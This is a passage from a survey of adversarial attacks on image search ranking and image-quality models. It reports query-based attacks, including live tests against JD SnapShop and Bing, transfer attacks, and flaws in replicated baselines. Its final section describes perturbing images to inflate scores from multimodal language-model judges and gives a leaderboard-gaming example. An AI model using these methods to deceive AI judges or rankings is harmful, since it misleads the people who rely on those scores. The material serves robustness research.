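For each pair of chosen products, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if both appear in the results in the desired order, and −1 if they appear in the wrong order or either is missing. If all the chosen products appear in the results, $\tau_S$ equals Kendall's coefficient between the desired and the actual order.

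Five products form ten pairs. If seven are right and three are wrong, $\tau_S$ is 0.4. Correcting one of the wrong pairs raises it to 0.6, so $\tau_S$ changes in much larger steps than SROCC does over a big dataset.

The experiments compared five ways to maximise $\tau_S$, with 1,000 queries per attack. Three search by sampling: random search, a version that learns which perturbations to draw, and particle swarm optimisation. The other two, NES and SPSA, estimate a gradient and generally did best. The table shows results on Stanford Online Products, a dataset of product photographs, with five chosen products and a random target order for each attack. Without an attack, the average $\tau_S$ is zero.

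| Visible results | Method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | NES | 0.254 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| All | SPSA | 0.237 | 0.284 | 0.293 | 0.318 |
| First 50 | NES | 0.247 | 0.283 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| First 50 | SPSA | 0.241 | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.303 |
| First 5 | NES | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| First 5 | SPSA | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.144 |

When only the first few results are visible, NES does worse with a larger perturbation budget. This is a failure of the search, because a larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation and so cannot make the true optimum worse. Large perturbations push the chosen products out of the visible results, and once fewer than two remain, every pair counts as −1. Further changes then usually leave the score the same, so NES cannot tell which direction to search. The same happens with small changes to an image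 under SROCC.

Gradients were much more effective than queries on these photographs. With perturbations of at most 4/255 and no penalty for moving products down the list, a white-box attack reached a $\tau_S$ of 0.932, compared with 0.284 for the best query search. But it also moved the products down the list by hundreds of places, so it would be useless against a service that shows only 50 results.

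### Tests on two live services

Zhou and colleagues also attacked JD SnapShop, an image search service run by a large Chinese retailer. It returned 50 products per query and allowed each user 500 queries a day. In one demonstration, they aimed to keep the first product in place and reverse the order of the next four. Four of the ten pairs among these five products were already in the desired order, so $\tau_S$ started at −0.2. After 200 queries, which took about 170 seconds, the attack had put all ten pairs in the desired order with a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

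They then ran larger tests on JD SnapShop and on Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, with 100 queries per attack and random target orders.

| Service | Budget | Chosen products | Attacks | Average $\tau_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD SnapShop | 1/255 | 10 | 200 | 0.187 |
| JD SnapShop | 1/255 | 25 | 153 | 0.039 |
| Bing | 8/255 | 5 | 105 | 0.452 |
| Bing | 8/255 | 10 | 95 | 0.152 |
| Bing | 8/255 | 25 | 93 | 0.001 |

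An average of 0.452 means about 73% of the pairs were in the desired order, compared with 50% by chance. With 25 products, the attack had almost no effect in 100 queries.

The attack works for short lists because the order of all the chosen products depends on a single image. One query returns the whole list, which is enough to compute the objective. The attacker also has to find only one perturbation, and Zhou and colleagues searched for it at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves 3,072 variables. For a quality model tested on 232 photographs, the attacker has to find 232 perturbations, and each query returns the score of only one image.

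Some target orders are also impossible to achieve with a single perturbation. A typical search model represents each image as a point and ranks products by their distance from the uploaded image. If products A, B and C lie on a straight line in that order, no uploaded image can be closest to A, next closest to C and farthest from B.

### Perturbations computed on another model

Transfer attacks avoid most of the queries, but perturbations found by query search hardly transfer between models. Ran and colleagues tested the images that had fooled each of their four models on the other three. The largest fall in SROCC was 0.14, when LIQE scored images made to fool TReS, and in many cases SROCC changed by 0.01 or less.

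Liu and colleagues had more success with SEGA, their transfer attack based on averaged gradients. On DBCNN with CLIVE, SEGA reduced the SROCC between the attacked and clean scores to 0.562. The next-best transfer attack, which adds the same pattern to every photograph, reduced it to 0.747.

Averaging over noisy copies of the image contributed most of the improvement. With one substitute model and no averaging, SROCC was 0.836. Using three substitutes lowered it to 0.786, averaging lowered it to 0.670, and doing both lowered it to 0.571. This suggests that the models' gradients agree better after averaging removes their fine detail. However, the single-pattern attack was stronger than SEGA against LinearityIQA on the KonIQ-10k photographs, where it reduced SROCC to 0.560 while SEGA left it at 0.800.

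The two papers' findings on transfer are compatible. A long query search probably fits the peculiarities of one model, while SEGA searches for directions that several models share. SEGA's budget of 0.03 is also about two and a half times as large as 3/255. SEGA still needs one query per image to the target model to find out whether the clean score is above or below 50.

Liu and colleagues also compared SEGA with both query attacks on DBCNN. SROCC is again between the scores before and after the attack.

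| Attack | Average score change | SROCC with clean scores | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold attack | 6.0 | 0.840 | 28.9 |
| Two-way random search | 41.2 | 0.682 | 29.9 |
| SEGA | 10.5 | 0.562 | 1.3 |

SEGA appears to disturb the ranking most and take the least time, but the results for the query attacks are hard to reconcile with the original papers. Yang and colleagues reported that the threshold attack lowered DBCNN's SROCC with MOS on CLIVE from 0.813 to 0.115. If the SROCC with the clean scores had been 0.840, the SROCC with MOS could not have fallen below about 0.37. The repeated attack was therefore much weaker than the original, even though two of the researchers worked on both papers.

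The SROCC of 0.682 for two-way random search is also puzzling. If the clean scores are spread across the scale, lowering the high ones and raising the low ones by about 41 points should reverse much of the ranking. The result suggests that most scores moved in the same direction, which could happen if, for example, the code still used a midpoint of 5 from the original 10-point scale for scores from 0 to 100. Until someone checks the code, the comparison is weak evidence that transfer attacks disturb rankings more than query attacks do.

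The baseline in the two query papers shows a similar discrepancy. Both papers adapted the same video attack and ran it on DBCNN with LIVE. Ran and colleagues measured an SROCC of 0.52 after the attack, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.874 with slightly fewer queries and larger pixel changes. Evaluators should therefore consider that a weak result for an adapted attack may come from a fault in the adaptation.

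### Multimodal language models as judges

Developers increasingly use multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, to judge generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, study attacks that raise these judges' scores. They distinguish three ways in which a judge can produce a score:

- The judge answers one question, such as whether the image matches a description, and the score is the probability it assigns to "Yes".
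- The judge answers many small questions about objects and details, and a formula combines the answers.
- The judge writes a numerical rating, sometimes with an explanation.

The attacker can change the image but not the judge's instructions. Wang and colleagues found that existing attacks raised scores for all three kinds of judge, though often only to a limited extent. Their own attack makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" to simple questions about the image, and moves the model's internal representation of the image towards those of high-scoring images. It can therefore work even when the attacker doesn't know which questions the judge will ask.

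The attack only raises scores, which would do little to SROCC if it raised them all equally. But on a leaderboard of image generators, each developer controls only the images from their own system. Suppose three generators have average scores of 75, 74 and 71. If the third developer raises the score of each of their images by 5 points, their generator moves from last place to first. An ordinary attack on individual scores is enough, because the attacker doesn't need to coordinate different changes to different images.

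The form of the output affects how easily an attacker could do this with queries alone. A probability changes slightly with almost every perturbation, so it can guide a random search. If a judge returns only whole numbers from 0 to 10, most small perturbations leave the rating unchanged and give the search no guidance. SROCC is hard to search for the same reason.
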